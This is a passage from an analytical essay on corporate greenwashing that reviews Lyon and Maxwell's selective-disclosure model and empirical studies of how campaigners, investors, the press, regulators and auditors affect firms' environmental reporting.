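Lyon and Maxwell conclude that public policy may have to push firms to adopt these systems. American federal and state agencies were already offering incentives to adopt them, on the untested assumption that the systems improve environmental performance. The argument from disclosure instead depends on the system informing the manager and on outsiders knowing that it does.

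The result that firms gain nothing may be slightly too strong, because Lyon and Maxwell's formula for the firm's initial value leaves out the penalties it expects to pay later. A near-perfect system would spare the firm most of these, since it would rarely be tempted to tell a half-truth. But a firm that measured nothing would also avoid them, at lower cost.

### How much depends on the assumptions

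In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist investigates every incomplete report that contains a success. They chose a fixed rule because economists disagree about whether campaigners want a cleaner environment, more members or more donations. When firms disclose selectively, there is a one in three chance that the firm with r of 0.5 is hiding a failure, but only a one in eleven chance for the firm with r of 0.9. Campaigners with a limited budget would focus on the first kind of firm, so the better firms would face a lower α and have less reason to go quiet.

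Campaigners who weighed the time and money they spent against results would also find it hard to keep up the pressure. If the threat of exposure stopped all selective disclosure, investigations would find nothing, and a group that needs victories to raise money would move on to something else. Firms would notice and start disclosing selectively again, so some greenwashing would probably survive even where the penalty for exposure was very high.

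Lyon and Maxwell's model assumes that the activist never makes mistakes. The activist needs hard evidence to punish a firm, so honest firms are safe, and a firm that knows of no failures always announces its successes. In practice, a company can be wrongly accused of greenwashing. The firm with r of 0.9 that knows of one success, and nothing about its other activity, gains only 0.18 by announcing the success when other firms are selective. A modest risk of a wrongful campaign would be enough to keep it quiet. Silence of this kind may be closer to what managers mean by greenhushing. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* adds reputational threat to the theory of voluntary disclosure to explain why very active firms may under-report their work, and examines 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022.

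The model assumes that firms can omit figures but cannot lie. If they could lie, some would respond to scrutiny of partial reports by falsifying the missing figure, since a complete report would not trigger an investigation. Whether they did would depend on how easily outsiders could check the figure and how severely fraud was punished, so the model fits best where outsiders can check the figures.

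Investors in Lyon and Maxwell's model always draw the right conclusion from a firm's silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) instead assumes wishful thinking, a consumer's tendency to believe the most agreeable story that he or she can rationalise. Such consumers might credit a silent firm with two successes. Pressure on half-truths would then push firms towards a silence that benefits them even more than it does in the model. *Silent Greenwashing* recommends mandatory disclosure, though its theory excludes features that buyers can see for themselves, such as whether a car has an electric engine.

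The prediction that good firms go quiet depends most on the assumption that silence costs them nothing beyond what investors deduct. With a mixed record and a high penalty for half-truths, the firm with r of 0.9 is worth 1.55 if it is silent and 1 if it is open. It would prefer to be open only if silence cost it a further amount of more than half the value of a success. Customers who refuse to buy from firms that do not report might impose that cost, and so might a law.

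In the model, the firm cannot change its environmental performance, r. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge this and leave the choice of environmental projects to later research. The model therefore cannot show whether campaigns make firms cleaner, which is presumably what most campaigners care about.

### When investors impose the penalty

*Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models firms that each have a true environmental value, which investors cannot see, and an environmental score, which a rating agency publishes. A firm can spend money on greening, which raises the true value, or on communication, which raises the score directly and may be deceptive. The rating agency gradually corrects the score towards the true value, and occasional controversies correct it suddenly by revealing part of the gap between the two.

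Investors accept lower returns from firms with high scores, so a high score makes capital cheaper. When a controversy shows that a firm's score was wrong, investors demand higher returns from that firm. This penalty grows with the square of the revealed error and fades with time.

Whether a firm greenwashes at all depends on this condition:

cost of greening / cost of communication > speed of correction / firm's discount rate.

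The discount rate measures the firm's impatience. If the agency and the controversies together remove half of the gap per year on average, and the firm discounts the future at 10 percent, the cut-off is 5. The firm will then greenwash if greening costs 20 times as much as communication at the margin, but not if it costs 4 times as much. In the paper's central calibration, the cut-off is 5.7.

The investors' penalty does not appear in the condition, so a larger penalty reduces how much a firm greenwashes but cannot stop it altogether. This differs from Lyon and Maxwell's result that a large enough penalty eliminates half-truths, probably because the penalties have different shapes. Cartellier and colleagues square the error, so an exaggeration a tenth as large draws a hundredth of the penalty, and a very small one draws almost none. Lyon and Maxwell's activist imposes the same penalty P however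 much the half-truth flattered the firm. A place on a list of the worst greenwashers is something like a fixed penalty, while share prices probably react more to large deceptions than to small ones. If real penalties are a mixture, outside pressure should be better at preventing serious exaggeration than mild exaggeration.

The two models also differ on what happens after a scandal. In the investor model, a firm greenwashes most when its score is accurate, because there is not yet a gap between its score and its actual performance to expose. After a controversy lowers an inflated score, the firm starts inflating it again.

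The penalty improves real performance by shifting effort from communication to greening. In equilibrium, a firm's marginal spending on the two adds up to a fixed amount that depends on the discount rate and how much investors value a green score. So firms say less under pressure in this model too, but they also become cleaner, which Lyon and Maxwell's fixed r rules out. Investors' preference for green companies, on its own, increases both greening and greenwashing.

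Better rating agencies and harsher investors are substitutes, so improving the agency adds little once investors penalise errors heavily. More frequent or more revealing controversies strengthen the penalty's effect. Journalists' and campaigners' work to uncover problems is therefore more useful when investors care about the results, much as α and P multiply each other in Lyon and Maxwell's expected penalty.

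The empirical support is indirect, because nobody can observe a firm's true environmental value. Cartellier and colleagues used monthly news-based scores of global companies from December 2015 to December 2022 and found that average environmental communication was positive 98.8 percent of the time. Companies also communicated more when their scores had fallen, as the model implies. Firms trying to prop up their scores would do this, but honest firms might also respond to bad publicity with good news. The data do not show whether a heavier penalty reduces greenwashing.

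### Requiring disclosure by law

In a 2006 working paper version of their article, Lyon and Maxwell also considered mandatory disclosure. They concluded that it could work better than audits by campaigners, but that the necessary penalties might be "so large as to be politically unpalatable". In that case, a mix of mandatory rules, campaigners' audits and environmental management systems might be needed.

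The 2011 model shows why the penalties might have to be so large. If a law requires firms to publish every result they know, and everyone expects them to obey, investors assume that a firm doesn't know any result it hasn't published. They value each missing result at the average, r, on a scale where a failure is worth 0 and a success 1. A firm with r of 0.9 gains 0.9 from each failure it conceals, so the expected fine has to be at least 0.9 per failure. If a regulator catches one concealed failure in 20, the fine has to be at least 18 times the difference in value between a success and a failure. The regulator must also show that the manager knew of the failure, so catching one in 20 seems optimistic for some kinds of pollution.

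By comparison, the campaigner can stop the same firm's half-truths with an expected penalty of 0.35. The campaigner needs a smaller penalty because the firm can choose to disclose nothing, which the law would forbid.

Management systems would make a smaller fine more effective by informing the manager of more of the firm's results. When r is one half, complete compliance requires an expected fine of 0.5 per concealed failure. If the expected fine is only 0.3 and the manager learns half of the results, the firm conceals every failure it knows about. If the manager learns 90 percent of the results, the firm conceals only about 15 percent of the failures it knows about, because investors give it little credit when a result is missing.

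## Measuring selectivity across 45 countries

Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that pressure from campaigners makes firms with poor records more open about them. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou looked for a similar pattern in environmental reporting from 2004 to 2007 by 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries. In *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, an early draft of the project, Marquis and Toffel (2012) note that the share of the world's 250 largest companies issuing a sustainability report rose from less than half in 2004 to more than 80 percent by 2008.

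Marquis and Toffel describe the method and results in detail in a later working paper, which covers the same years and the same number of companies and countries as the published article. The coefficients given here come from the working paper and may differ slightly from the published ones.

### How the score works

Trucost tracks more than 700 environmental indicators and determines which are relevant to each company's industries. Its researchers then search the company's annual reports, environmental reports and website. They count an indicator as disclosed only if the company gives a figure for its worldwide operations. If a company admits to releasing arsenic but does not say how much, they do not count arsenic as disclosed.

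Marquis and Toffel illustrate the score with a railway company whose activities produce 27 pollutants. The company publishes figures for 22 of them, so its absolute disclosure ratio is 22/27, or 0.81. Trucost estimates the tonnage of each pollutant and multiplies it by the pollutant's cost to society per ton, which was $31 for greenhouse gases. The 22 published pollutants account for 51 percent of the total cost, so the weighted disclosure ratio is 0.51. The five unpublished ones, which might be ammonia, nitrous oxide, methane, refrigerant gases and volatile organic compounds, account for the rest. The selective disclosure magnitude is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

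The score can range from almost −1 to almost 1. If one of a company's 100 indicators represents 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others, the company scores 0.98 by reporting all but that one and −0.98 by reporting only that one.

The average score in the sample was −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 and a maximum of 0.63. So on average, companies' figures covered a larger share of their damage than of their indicators, which is the opposite of greenwashing as the study defines it.

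Negative scores make the results harder to interpret. If the railway company published only the five pollutants that it had been hiding, it would cover 19 percent of its indicators and 49 percent of its damage, and score −0.30. If it published all 27, it would score 0. By this measure, the company would be less selective when it hid about half of its damage than when it hid nothing. A lower score means that a company's figures lean towards its worst impacts, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the company discloses more.

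### What the researchers expected

Marquis and Toffel predicted that dirtier companies would be less selective. These companies have more to hide, but they also attract more attention and could be harmed more if caught, and Marquis and Toffel expected the attention to matter more. They cite research showing that oil companies with low ratings for social responsibility received more press coverage when they had spills.

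They also predicted that companies would be less selective if they were based in countries with stronger environmental campaigning, more freedom to criticise companies, or greater exposure to international expectations of openness, and that the difference would be largest among dirty companies. They measured campaigning by the number of environmental groups per million people, counting member organisations of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, such as the Sierra Club. They measured freedom to criticise companies with Freedom House's scores for civil liberties and political rights, and international exposure with a globalisation index that combines trade, tourism, internet access, the number of foreign embassies and other factors.

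The last two predictions concerned the company's own foreign ties. Marquis and Toffel expected less selectivity from companies with a foreign stock exchange listing and from those that relied more on foreign customers.

### The model

Companies in the same country share laws, customs and campaigners, so the 1,283 American companies in the sample are not 1,283 independent tests of how American institutions affect disclosure. Marquis and Toffel therefore used a hierarchical model, which nests companies within countries and gives each country its own baseline. They also calculated margins of error that allow for similarities between companies in the same country. The data have 15,037 observations, each covering one company in one year.

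The model controls for the year and the company's broad industry, sales, profits, workforce and reputation. Its country-level controls include income per head, corruption, press freedom, accounting standards and whether the country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

Of the 4,750 companies, 53 percent are from the United States, Britain and Japan, while only two are from Peru and four from Hungary. For questions about national institutions, the sample is much smaller than the total suggests.

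### What they found

The table gives the main results when each trait has the same effect on every company. A negative number means less selectivity.

| Trait | Change in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Company is dirtier by one standard deviation | −0.101 | 0.009 |
| Country has more environmental groups per head, by one standard deviation | +0.003 | 0.011 |
| Country has stronger civil liberties, by one standard deviation | +0.001 | 0.015 |
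| Country is more globalised, by one standard deviation | −0.105 | 0.014 |
| Company has a foreign stock exchange listing | −0.027 | 0.004 |
| Company makes all its sales abroad instead of none | −0.019 | 0.010 |
| Country has more press freedom, by one point on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.069 | 0.054 |

Dirtier companies were less selective, as Marquis and Toffel predicted. An increase of one standard deviation in environmental damage was associated with a decrease of 0.44 standard deviations in the selectivity score. Companies from more globalised countries and companies with foreign listings were also less selective. The result for foreign sales is only marginally significant (p = 0.06), and in one version of the model it is not significant even at that level.

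Environmental groups and civil liberties had no detectable effect on the average company, but their effect depended on how dirty the company was. At the average density of environmental groups, a company one standard deviation dirtier scores 0.103 lower. Where the density is one standard deviation higher, it scores 0.119 lower.

The same coefficients imply that when the density of environmental groups rises by one standard deviation, a company of average cleanliness scores about the same. A company one standard deviation dirtier than average scores 0.014 lower, and the dirtiest company in the sample scores 0.053 lower, about a quarter of the score's standard deviation. A company one standard deviation cleaner than average scores 0.018 higher. This rise is partly a product of the straight-line model, in which a fall among dirty companies has to come with a rise among clean ones if the average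 effect is about zero.

Civil liberties show the same pattern, with a smaller but more precisely estimated interaction (0.012, standard error 0.003). The effect of globalisation is also stronger among dirty companies, but it is substantial for the average company too.

The claim that scrutiny by environmental groups reduces selective disclosure therefore rests on interactions. The published abstract says that the pattern holds for damaging companies, "particularly those in countries where they are more exposed to scrutiny and global norms". *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a popular summary by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, describes scrutiny from civil society as a key factor in whether companies greenwash, and adds later that the finding on environmental groups concerns companies with poor environmental performance. People who cite the study often need only the general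 point about civil society, but the data do not show that more campaigners make companies in general less selective.

The estimated effect of press freedom is in the expected direction but indistinguishable from zero. This does not show that the press is unimportant. Press freedom and civil liberties have a correlation of 0.57 across the sample, which makes their effects hard to separate in a model that includes both. Marquis and Toffel also did not test whether press freedom matters more for dirty companies, where the effect of civil liberties appeared. The index also measures threats to journalists and censorship, not how often newspapers investigate companies.

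### How solid the globalisation and listing results are

The effect of globalisation is probably smaller than it looks. Marquis and Toffel had no index for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Bermuda, so they entered zeros and added a variable that marks the missing values. This technique is common, but here it inflates the index's standard deviation, because the other countries average about 0.77. The summary statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.09 without the zeros, instead of 0.20. A typical difference between countries would then be associated with a fall of about 0.05 in the score, which is a fifth of the score's standard deviation instead of nearly half.

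The globalisation effect was no longer significant when the researchers handled missing values with a different statistical method, though they note that this method ignores the nesting of companies within countries. Other things being equal, companies in richer countries were more selective. Globalised countries are often rich, so the two effects partly offset each other.

Companies choose whether to list abroad, and those already comfortable with openness may be more willing to do so, so a foreign listing may be a sign of openness rather than a cause of it. The study counts 72 percent of observations as having a foreign listing, so high a share that it probably includes minor secondary listings with few reporting demands. The working paper also describes companies without a foreign listing as almost twice as selective as the others, but this ratio means little because the average scores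 it compares, −0.051 and −0.106, are both below zero.

The foreign sales data are the weakest. They were missing for 3,224 of the 4,750 companies, so this part of the study depends on about a third of the sample.

### Why dirtier companies might score lower

The link between pollution and selectivity is the strongest result, and it appears in both the 2012 draft and the later working paper, although the draft covered 4,484 companies in 38 countries from 2005 to 2008. The explanation changed between the two. In 2012, Marquis and Toffel distinguished companies that are visible because they pollute from companies that are simply famous, and found that fame reduced selectivity only in countries where civil society could scrutinise companies. In the later version, they use reputation only as a control and test whether the link between pollution and selectivity varies with country traits. Such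 revisions are common, but the more combinations researchers try, the more likely they are to find a significant one by chance, so the pollution result deserves more confidence than the interactions with country traits.

Part of the link may come from the measures themselves, because both use Trucost's damage estimates. The imaginary company in the study's appendix reports $300,000 of greenhouse gas damage and hides $700,000 of arsenic damage, so it scores 0.2. If Trucost mistakenly doubled its greenhouse gas estimate, the company would appear to cause $1.3 million of damage and report 46 percent of it, and its score would fall to 0.04. It would look dirtier and less selective, though nothing about it had changed. If Trucost doubled the arsenic estimate instead, the company would look dirtier and more selective, with a score of 0.32. Greenhouse gases are probably the pollutant that companies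 report most often, so errors of the first type, which would exaggerate the link, are likely to be more common.

Because Trucost works from revenue and industry, "dirtier" also has a narrow meaning in this study. After the model controls for sales and broad industry, most of the remaining difference in damage comes from a company's exact mix of businesses. For example, one broad industry covers electricity, gas and sanitary services, so it can include both coal-burning power companies and water utilities. The study therefore shows that companies in dirtier lines of business are less selective, but it shows little about companies that are badly run by the standards of their own line of business.

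Those companies may also have other reasons to report their main pollutant. A steel, cement or power company gets a strongly negative score if it reports only greenhouse gases. From 2005, large industrial emitters in the European Union had to measure their carbon emissions for its emissions trading scheme, so they already had the figure, and many investors were asking for it. Marquis and Toffel controlled for whether a country was bound by Kyoto targets and found no effect, but this variable is the same for every company in a country, so it does not distinguish the companies that had to measure their emissions.

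Regulation could also make heavy polluters less selective because the law often requires them to monitor their emissions, so they are more likely to know their own results. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company that is known to be well informed tells fewer half-truths even if the penalty for exposure stays the same. The 45-country data cannot separate this explanation from fear of campaigners.

Companies that disclose nothing score 0. If clean companies were mostly silent and dirty ones reported their greenhouse gases, dirty companies would score lower even when all the companies that report were equally honest. Marquis and Toffel ruled out this explanation for the lower scores by rerunning the analysis without the silent companies, which gave nearly identical results.

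Other problems are harder to fix. The study is observational, and no event in it changed scrutiny for some companies but not others. It has only one count of environmental groups for each country, so it can estimate the effect of campaigning only by comparing countries, which differ in many other ways. A mining company with its headquarters in London and its mines in Africa counts as British, even if its most determined critics live near the mines. Marquis and Toffel tried to measure conditions in the countries where companies made their sales but could not get the data. They also could not observe managers' motives.

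### Later studies across countries

Later researchers have mostly measured something different, such as the gap between a company's disclosure and its performance. Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, studied 1,925 large companies in 47 countries and territories. They ranked each company against its peers on the quantity of its environmental, social and governance (ESG) disclosure, as scored by Bloomberg, and on its actual performance, as scored by the data provider Asset4. They counted a company as a greenwasher if it ranked much higher for disclosure than for performance.

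They found less greenwashing among companies that had more independent directors, had more institutional investors, were listed in more than one country, or were based in less corrupt countries. Independent directors and institutional investors had the strongest effects. The 45-country study included neither factor, and its measure of corruption was not significant.

The two scores can differ sharply for the same company. An oil company that publishes every figure it has, including the worst, scores 0 on Marquis and Toffel's measure, but Yu and colleagues would probably count it as a greenwasher, because it discloses a lot and performs badly. Both studies nevertheless found that foreign listings had a favourable effect. But the same objection applies to both findings, since companies that are already open may be the ones that list abroad.

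*Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement* (2024) uses environmental incidents instead. It defines greenwashing as improving one's environmental rating while being responsible for severe environmental damage, and about 7 percent of companies did this at least once in 13 years. Companies were less likely to do so if they had more independent directors, more attention from investors or headquarters in a country with an environmentally aware population. The paper describes the wider evidence on company boards as inconclusive. People who care about the environment are presumably more likely to notice and report incidents, which should raise the count in their countries, so the finding on public awareness is somewhat more convincing than it would be with another measure.

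In that study, greenwashing was most common in energy, utilities and materials, which are among the dirtiest industries. A company has to cause severe damage to meet the 2024 definition, and few banks or software companies could do that. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the 45-country study, where dirtier companies were less selective.

The largest of these studies, *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when countries make ESG reporting compulsory. It covers 99,661 annual observations of 7,939 companies in 53 countries. Countries introduced their rules at different times, so the researchers could compare companies before and after a new rule with companies in countries that had not changed theirs, which is a stronger design than comparing countries at a single time. They measured the outcome with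 data from RepRisk, a company that records incidents in which the media or campaigners accuse a company of misleading ESG communication.

After the rules came in, the chance that a company was accused in a given year rose by about 1.1 percentage points, from a base of 3.9 percent. The rise came quickly, with no sign of a trend beforehand. It was concentrated among larger companies and those followed by financial analysts, and was greater in countries with free media, active civil society and effective government. Share prices also fell more in response to accusations after the rules than before, mainly when the accusation was severe, new and widely reported.

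Taken at face value, this reverses the 45-country pattern, because misleading claims increased most where scrutiny was strongest. Akyildirim and colleagues argue that outsiders caught more companies because they could check claims against the newly required figures, and that companies behaved no worse. In Lyon and Maxwell's terms, exposure became both more likely and more damaging. That should eventually deter some misleading claims, but the study found no overall fall in accusations and could not measure the claims that nobody caught.

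The selectivity score avoids this problem because it counts missing figures whether or not anyone has complained about them. But the 2026 study does not independently confirm the 45-country result. Akyildirim and colleagues attribute the rise to detection by assuming that companies tempted to mislead would do so most where few people are watching, an assumption they support partly by citing the 45-country study. If the assumption is wrong, the rise could instead have come from companies in closely watched countries making more misleading claims in response to the new rules.

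## Evidence on the press, campaigners, regulators and auditors

Some studies of scrutiny measure what companies report and others measure how much they pollute, and an effect on one is weak evidence of an effect on the other. Most of the studies compare companies that attracted pressure with companies that did not, so the pressure may not have caused any difference between them.

### Reporting with few checks

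The American government's voluntary greenhouse gas registry shows what companies report when hardly anyone is checking. According to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), the Energy Department kept the rules "intentionally flexible" so that as many companies as possible would take part. Companies could report either single projects or total emissions, and could choose which gases to include. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 companies and other organisations had taken part.

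Companies could also choose what to measure a reduction against. According to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE’s voluntary climate registry program*, they could use any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years, or a hypothetical baseline. Suppose a utility that emits 10 million tonnes a year opens a coal plant that adds 1 million and refits an old plant to save 200,000. Its emissions have risen by 8 percent, but it can truthfully report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes.

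*Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Emission Reductions Continue to Rise*, in Engineered Systems, reported 212 million tonnes of voluntary reductions and offsets for one year in the late 1990s, about 3.2 percent of American emissions. NRDC, an American environmental group, pointed out to the Senate that the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 20.3 percent between 1990 and 1999, although 100 power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects. Emissions might have risen faster without those projects, so the increase does not prove that any of them was a sham.

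Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, checked individual utilities' claims against their fuel records. Utilities must tell the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission how much fuel they burn. A company officer certifies the figures, an outside accountant checks them, and the officer can face significant penalties. Power plants had no practical way to capture carbon in those years, so the fuel a utility burned gives a good estimate of its emissions. Utilities in the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose. In an early version of the study, 323 of the 550 reports coincided with an increase in emissions.

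The participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, and taking part had no significant effect on how their carbon intensity changed over time. Consultants advised companies that voluntary reductions might delay regulation. If regulation came anyway, participants could ask for credit for the reductions they had already made.

The comparison with utilities outside the registry is weaker. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* notes that companies choose whether to join such programmes, so those that join may differ from those that don't. Utilities outside this registry were more likely to be shrinking, which would lower their emissions regardless of their views on climate. The evidence of selective reporting comes from comparing each utility's claims with its own fuel use, which avoids this problem.

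Utilities headquartered in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, were less likely to join the registry. Kim and Lyon suggest that environmental groups saw the registry as a form of greenwash. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that pressure reduces half-truths, but some of the utilities that stayed out may have said nothing rather than become more open.

The Energy Department tightened the rules in 2006 and added independent verification, but the programme lost its funding and closed to new reports in 2011. In 2025 the department proposed to rescind the verification rules. Lewis (2025) supported the proposal on behalf of a free-market think tank in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*.

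### Shareholders

The Carbon Disclosure Project, now called CDP, began as an effort by institutional investors to persuade companies to publish their carbon emissions and their plans for managing them. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to Public and Private Politics*, found that companies were more likely to disclose this information if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them or against other companies in the same industry. The threat of state regulation had a similar effect, even when legislators were targeting other industries.

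Lyon and Maxwell cite this study as support for their model because resolutions had more effect on companies in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil, utilities and transport, which they call "precisely the effect we predict." The result does match their prediction that dirty firms become more open under pressure. But the activist in their model punishes half-truths and leaves silent firms alone, whereas a shareholder resolution of this kind is aimed at firms that don't disclose. The companies that responded may have wanted to end a dispute with their owners, while firms in the model respond because they fear exposure.

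Shareholders might also pick companies that are already about to disclose, which would make their resolutions look more effective than they are. To address this, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, studied waves of identical proposals that some investors send to every company in their portfolio. Whether a company receives one depends much more on who owns its shares than on anything the company has done. When Flammer and colleagues used only this variation, environmental proposals still increased disclosure to CDP.

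This is stronger causal evidence than a simple comparison but weaker than an experiment, because investors may choose their portfolios for reasons related to disclosure. Proposals from institutional investors worked better than others, and those from long-term institutional investors worked best. Companies that disclosed after such proposals also achieved higher valuations.

Most shareholder proposals receive little support, but they sometimes work. In 2017, ExxonMobil opposed a proposal to disclose how climate change might hurt the company, but 63 percent of shareholders backed it. Although the vote was not binding, ExxonMobil later agreed to report the risks.

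Flammer and colleagues studied disclosure of the risks that climate change poses to a company, such as floods at its factories or new carbon taxes, rather than the damage the company does. A company can describe its exposure to hurricanes in detail while saying little about its own pollution. So the study shows that owners can get information out of reluctant managers, but not that they can get the information environmental campaigners most want.

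### Protesters and regulators

Protests and political pressure seem to affect companies in different ways. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (2015) studied American petroleum companies from 1982 to 2010. Companies tended to change their internal practices when climate activists testified at congressional hearings, and to change how they presented themselves publicly when activists protested against them directly. Companies that faced more of one kind of pressure responded less to the other.

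Activists choose which companies to protest against, so the study cannot rule out that they targeted the ones most inclined to respond with public relations. Its findings are still a reason not to judge a campaign by what a company says afterwards, since a company can answer a protest with a press release, which could cost it much less than a new law.

In a 2014 study, Christopher Marquis and Cuili Qian examined social responsibility reporting by about 1,600 listed Chinese companies from 2006 to 2009, when the government was signalling that it wanted companies to produce such reports. Companies that depended more on the government were generally more likely to publish one. Their reports matched the companies' actual practices more closely where the government was more likely to monitor them.

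A government request was enough to get firms to publish reports, but only the risk of monitoring improved their content. Marquis and Qian's study is correlational, and the regions with more capable regulators may also have had better-run companies. Their comparison is still useful, because someone who only counted reports would have concluded that the request had worked.

Governments can also require firms to report their emissions. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* found that American industrial facilities reduced their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9 percent after reporting became mandatory, apparently because managers could compare their facility with others.

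### The press

The best evidence on the press comes from a 2022 study by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, which examined local facilities of listed American companies after a local newspaper closed. Violations at those facilities rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15 percent. The larger rise in penalties suggests that violations increased more in severity than in number.

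Newspapers tend to close in places that are in economic trouble, and companies under financial strain might break more rules. Heese and colleagues found that local economic conditions did not explain the result. If anything, the estimate may be too low, because they could count only the violations that regulators caught, and regulators probably learn about some violations from reporters.

This is fairly good causal evidence that reporters affect what companies do, but not that they affect what companies disclose. A company might pollute more after a newspaper closes and leave its environmental report unchanged. The 45-country study used an index of press freedom to test for an effect on disclosure and found no clear one.

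Bad publicity can make emissions reports less accurate. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) studied 480 high-profile climate controversies between 2012 and 2021, comparing each company's reported emissions with those a statistical model predicted. In the four years after a controversy, companies under-reported relative to the model. They under-reported more if they had more discretion over how to report, had faced a greater backlash, or had avoided costly steps to reduce their emissions.

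A company that cut its emissions in a way the model missed would appear to under-report them. But it would probably have spent money on the cuts, and Gipper and colleagues found the largest gaps among companies that avoided that expense. Companies in the United States report carbon emissions largely by choice, according to the Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions*, so shareholders and customers also had little chance of noticing under-reporting.

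Even without a scandal, companies' emissions figures tend to be too low at first. *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025) describes a study of reports by 724 companies in the S&P 500 between 2010 and 2024. Companies routinely revised their emissions estimates, usually upward. Some of these revisions may be honest corrections as the data improved, though honest mistakes should be too high about as often as too low.

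Lyon and Maxwell's model assumes that firms don't report false figures, so its prediction that pressure reduces greenwash may hold for omissions but not for carbon figures, which outsiders find hard to check.

### After an accident

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Dennis Patten's 1992 study compared how much other oil companies wrote about the environment in their annual reports before and after the spill. On average, the amount doubled. Exxon had to tell its shareholders about an accident that cost it more than $2 billion within a year, but the other companies had not spilled anything, so their extra disclosure was a response to attention. This makes the spill a better test than comparing companies that attract different amounts of attention.

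Craig Deegan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2000 study of five major incidents. Companies in the affected industries generally disclosed more afterwards, including those outside the United States. Lyon and Maxwell take both studies as support for their model, in which a higher risk of exposure pushes companies with poor expected records towards full disclosure.

I would put less weight on them than Lyon and Maxwell do.

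Studies such as Patten's count how much companies wrote about the environment, and a company can double that space without mentioning a single failure. In 1996, Craig Deegan and Michaela Rankin examined the annual reports of Australian companies that regulators had successfully prosecuted for environmental offences, and found mostly favourable environmental news. If the oil companies wrote in the same way after the spill, the increase Patten found could be greenwash.

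Kim and Cheng, in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, found another way companies can disclose more without telling outsiders much. They studied American listed companies from 2003 to 2016 and sorted their environmental disclosures by whether the topic was likely to affect profits in that industry. Companies with poor environmental records gave a larger share of their disclosures to topics with little financial importance. Within those topics, they favoured less prominent issues and general commitments that outsiders could not easily check against results. Because the disclosures included bad news as well as good, a reader looking for greenwash in Lyon and Maxwell's sense might have missed the pattern.

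### Auditors

The strongest evidence in this field comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

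The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

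Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the new system almost certainly caused both changes. It is harder to say which part mattered most, since the plants got all the parts together. A government that adopted only the central fund, for example, could not count on the same results.

In Lyon and Maxwell's terms, the trial raised α, the chance that outsiders discover a failure. But the plants also responded by polluting less, and the auditors caught false readings. The model includes neither effect, so the trial is strong evidence that scrutiny works but not a direct test of the model.

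Auditors that companies hire voluntarily seem to do less good. Gipper and colleagues found that companies bought more third-party assurance after climate controversies, but assurance alone did not reduce their under-reporting. A company that pays for its own assurance can also decide what the auditor examines. For example, an auditor could have correctly confirmed that Royal Caribbean had installed advanced treatment systems on three ships without making the claim any less misleading.

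Researchers who studied emissions reporting in China reached a conclusion close to the Gujarat result. According to MIT, they recommended that governments or international bodies pay the verifiers, at least in the early years. They considered government back-checks essential if companies pay instead. They also wanted strong enforcement against verifiers who collude with companies.

### Understating and going quiet

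In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon returned to the greenhouse gas registry to study which utilities exaggerated their reductions and which understated them. For each year, they subtracted the actual reduction from the reported one and divided the result by the reported one, for 54 utilities that took part between 1995 and 2003. A utility that reported 100,000 tonnes and achieved 80,000 would have a gap of 20 percent, and one that reported the same amount but achieved 120,000 would have a gap of −20 percent.

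The median gap was 5.5 percent, and the most common gaps were close to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the early version of their first study, in which most reported reductions came from utilities whose emissions were rising, because a utility that reports a reduction while its emissions rise has a gap of more than 100 percent. The two studies used different samples and may have measured actual reductions from different starting points. The registry certainly allowed exaggeration, but it is less clear how much the typical utility exaggerated.

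Growing utilities exaggerated their emission reductions more, as Kim and Lyon had expected. Utilities in states that had deregulated their electricity markets were more likely to understate their reductions, especially when profits were low. Deregulation ended the guaranteed rate of return, so managers had to worry more about investors. In research that Kim and Lyon cite, share prices fell by about 1 percent, on average, when companies announced voluntary emission reductions.

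Kim and Lyon tested whether scrutiny weakened these effects, using Sierra Club membership, state enforcement actions and the environmental voting records of each state's members of Congress. All three made growing utilities exaggerate less. In a state with no Sierra Club members, 1 percent more growth went with 63.2 percent more exaggeration, compared with 22.6 percent at the average membership of 1.7 per thousand people.

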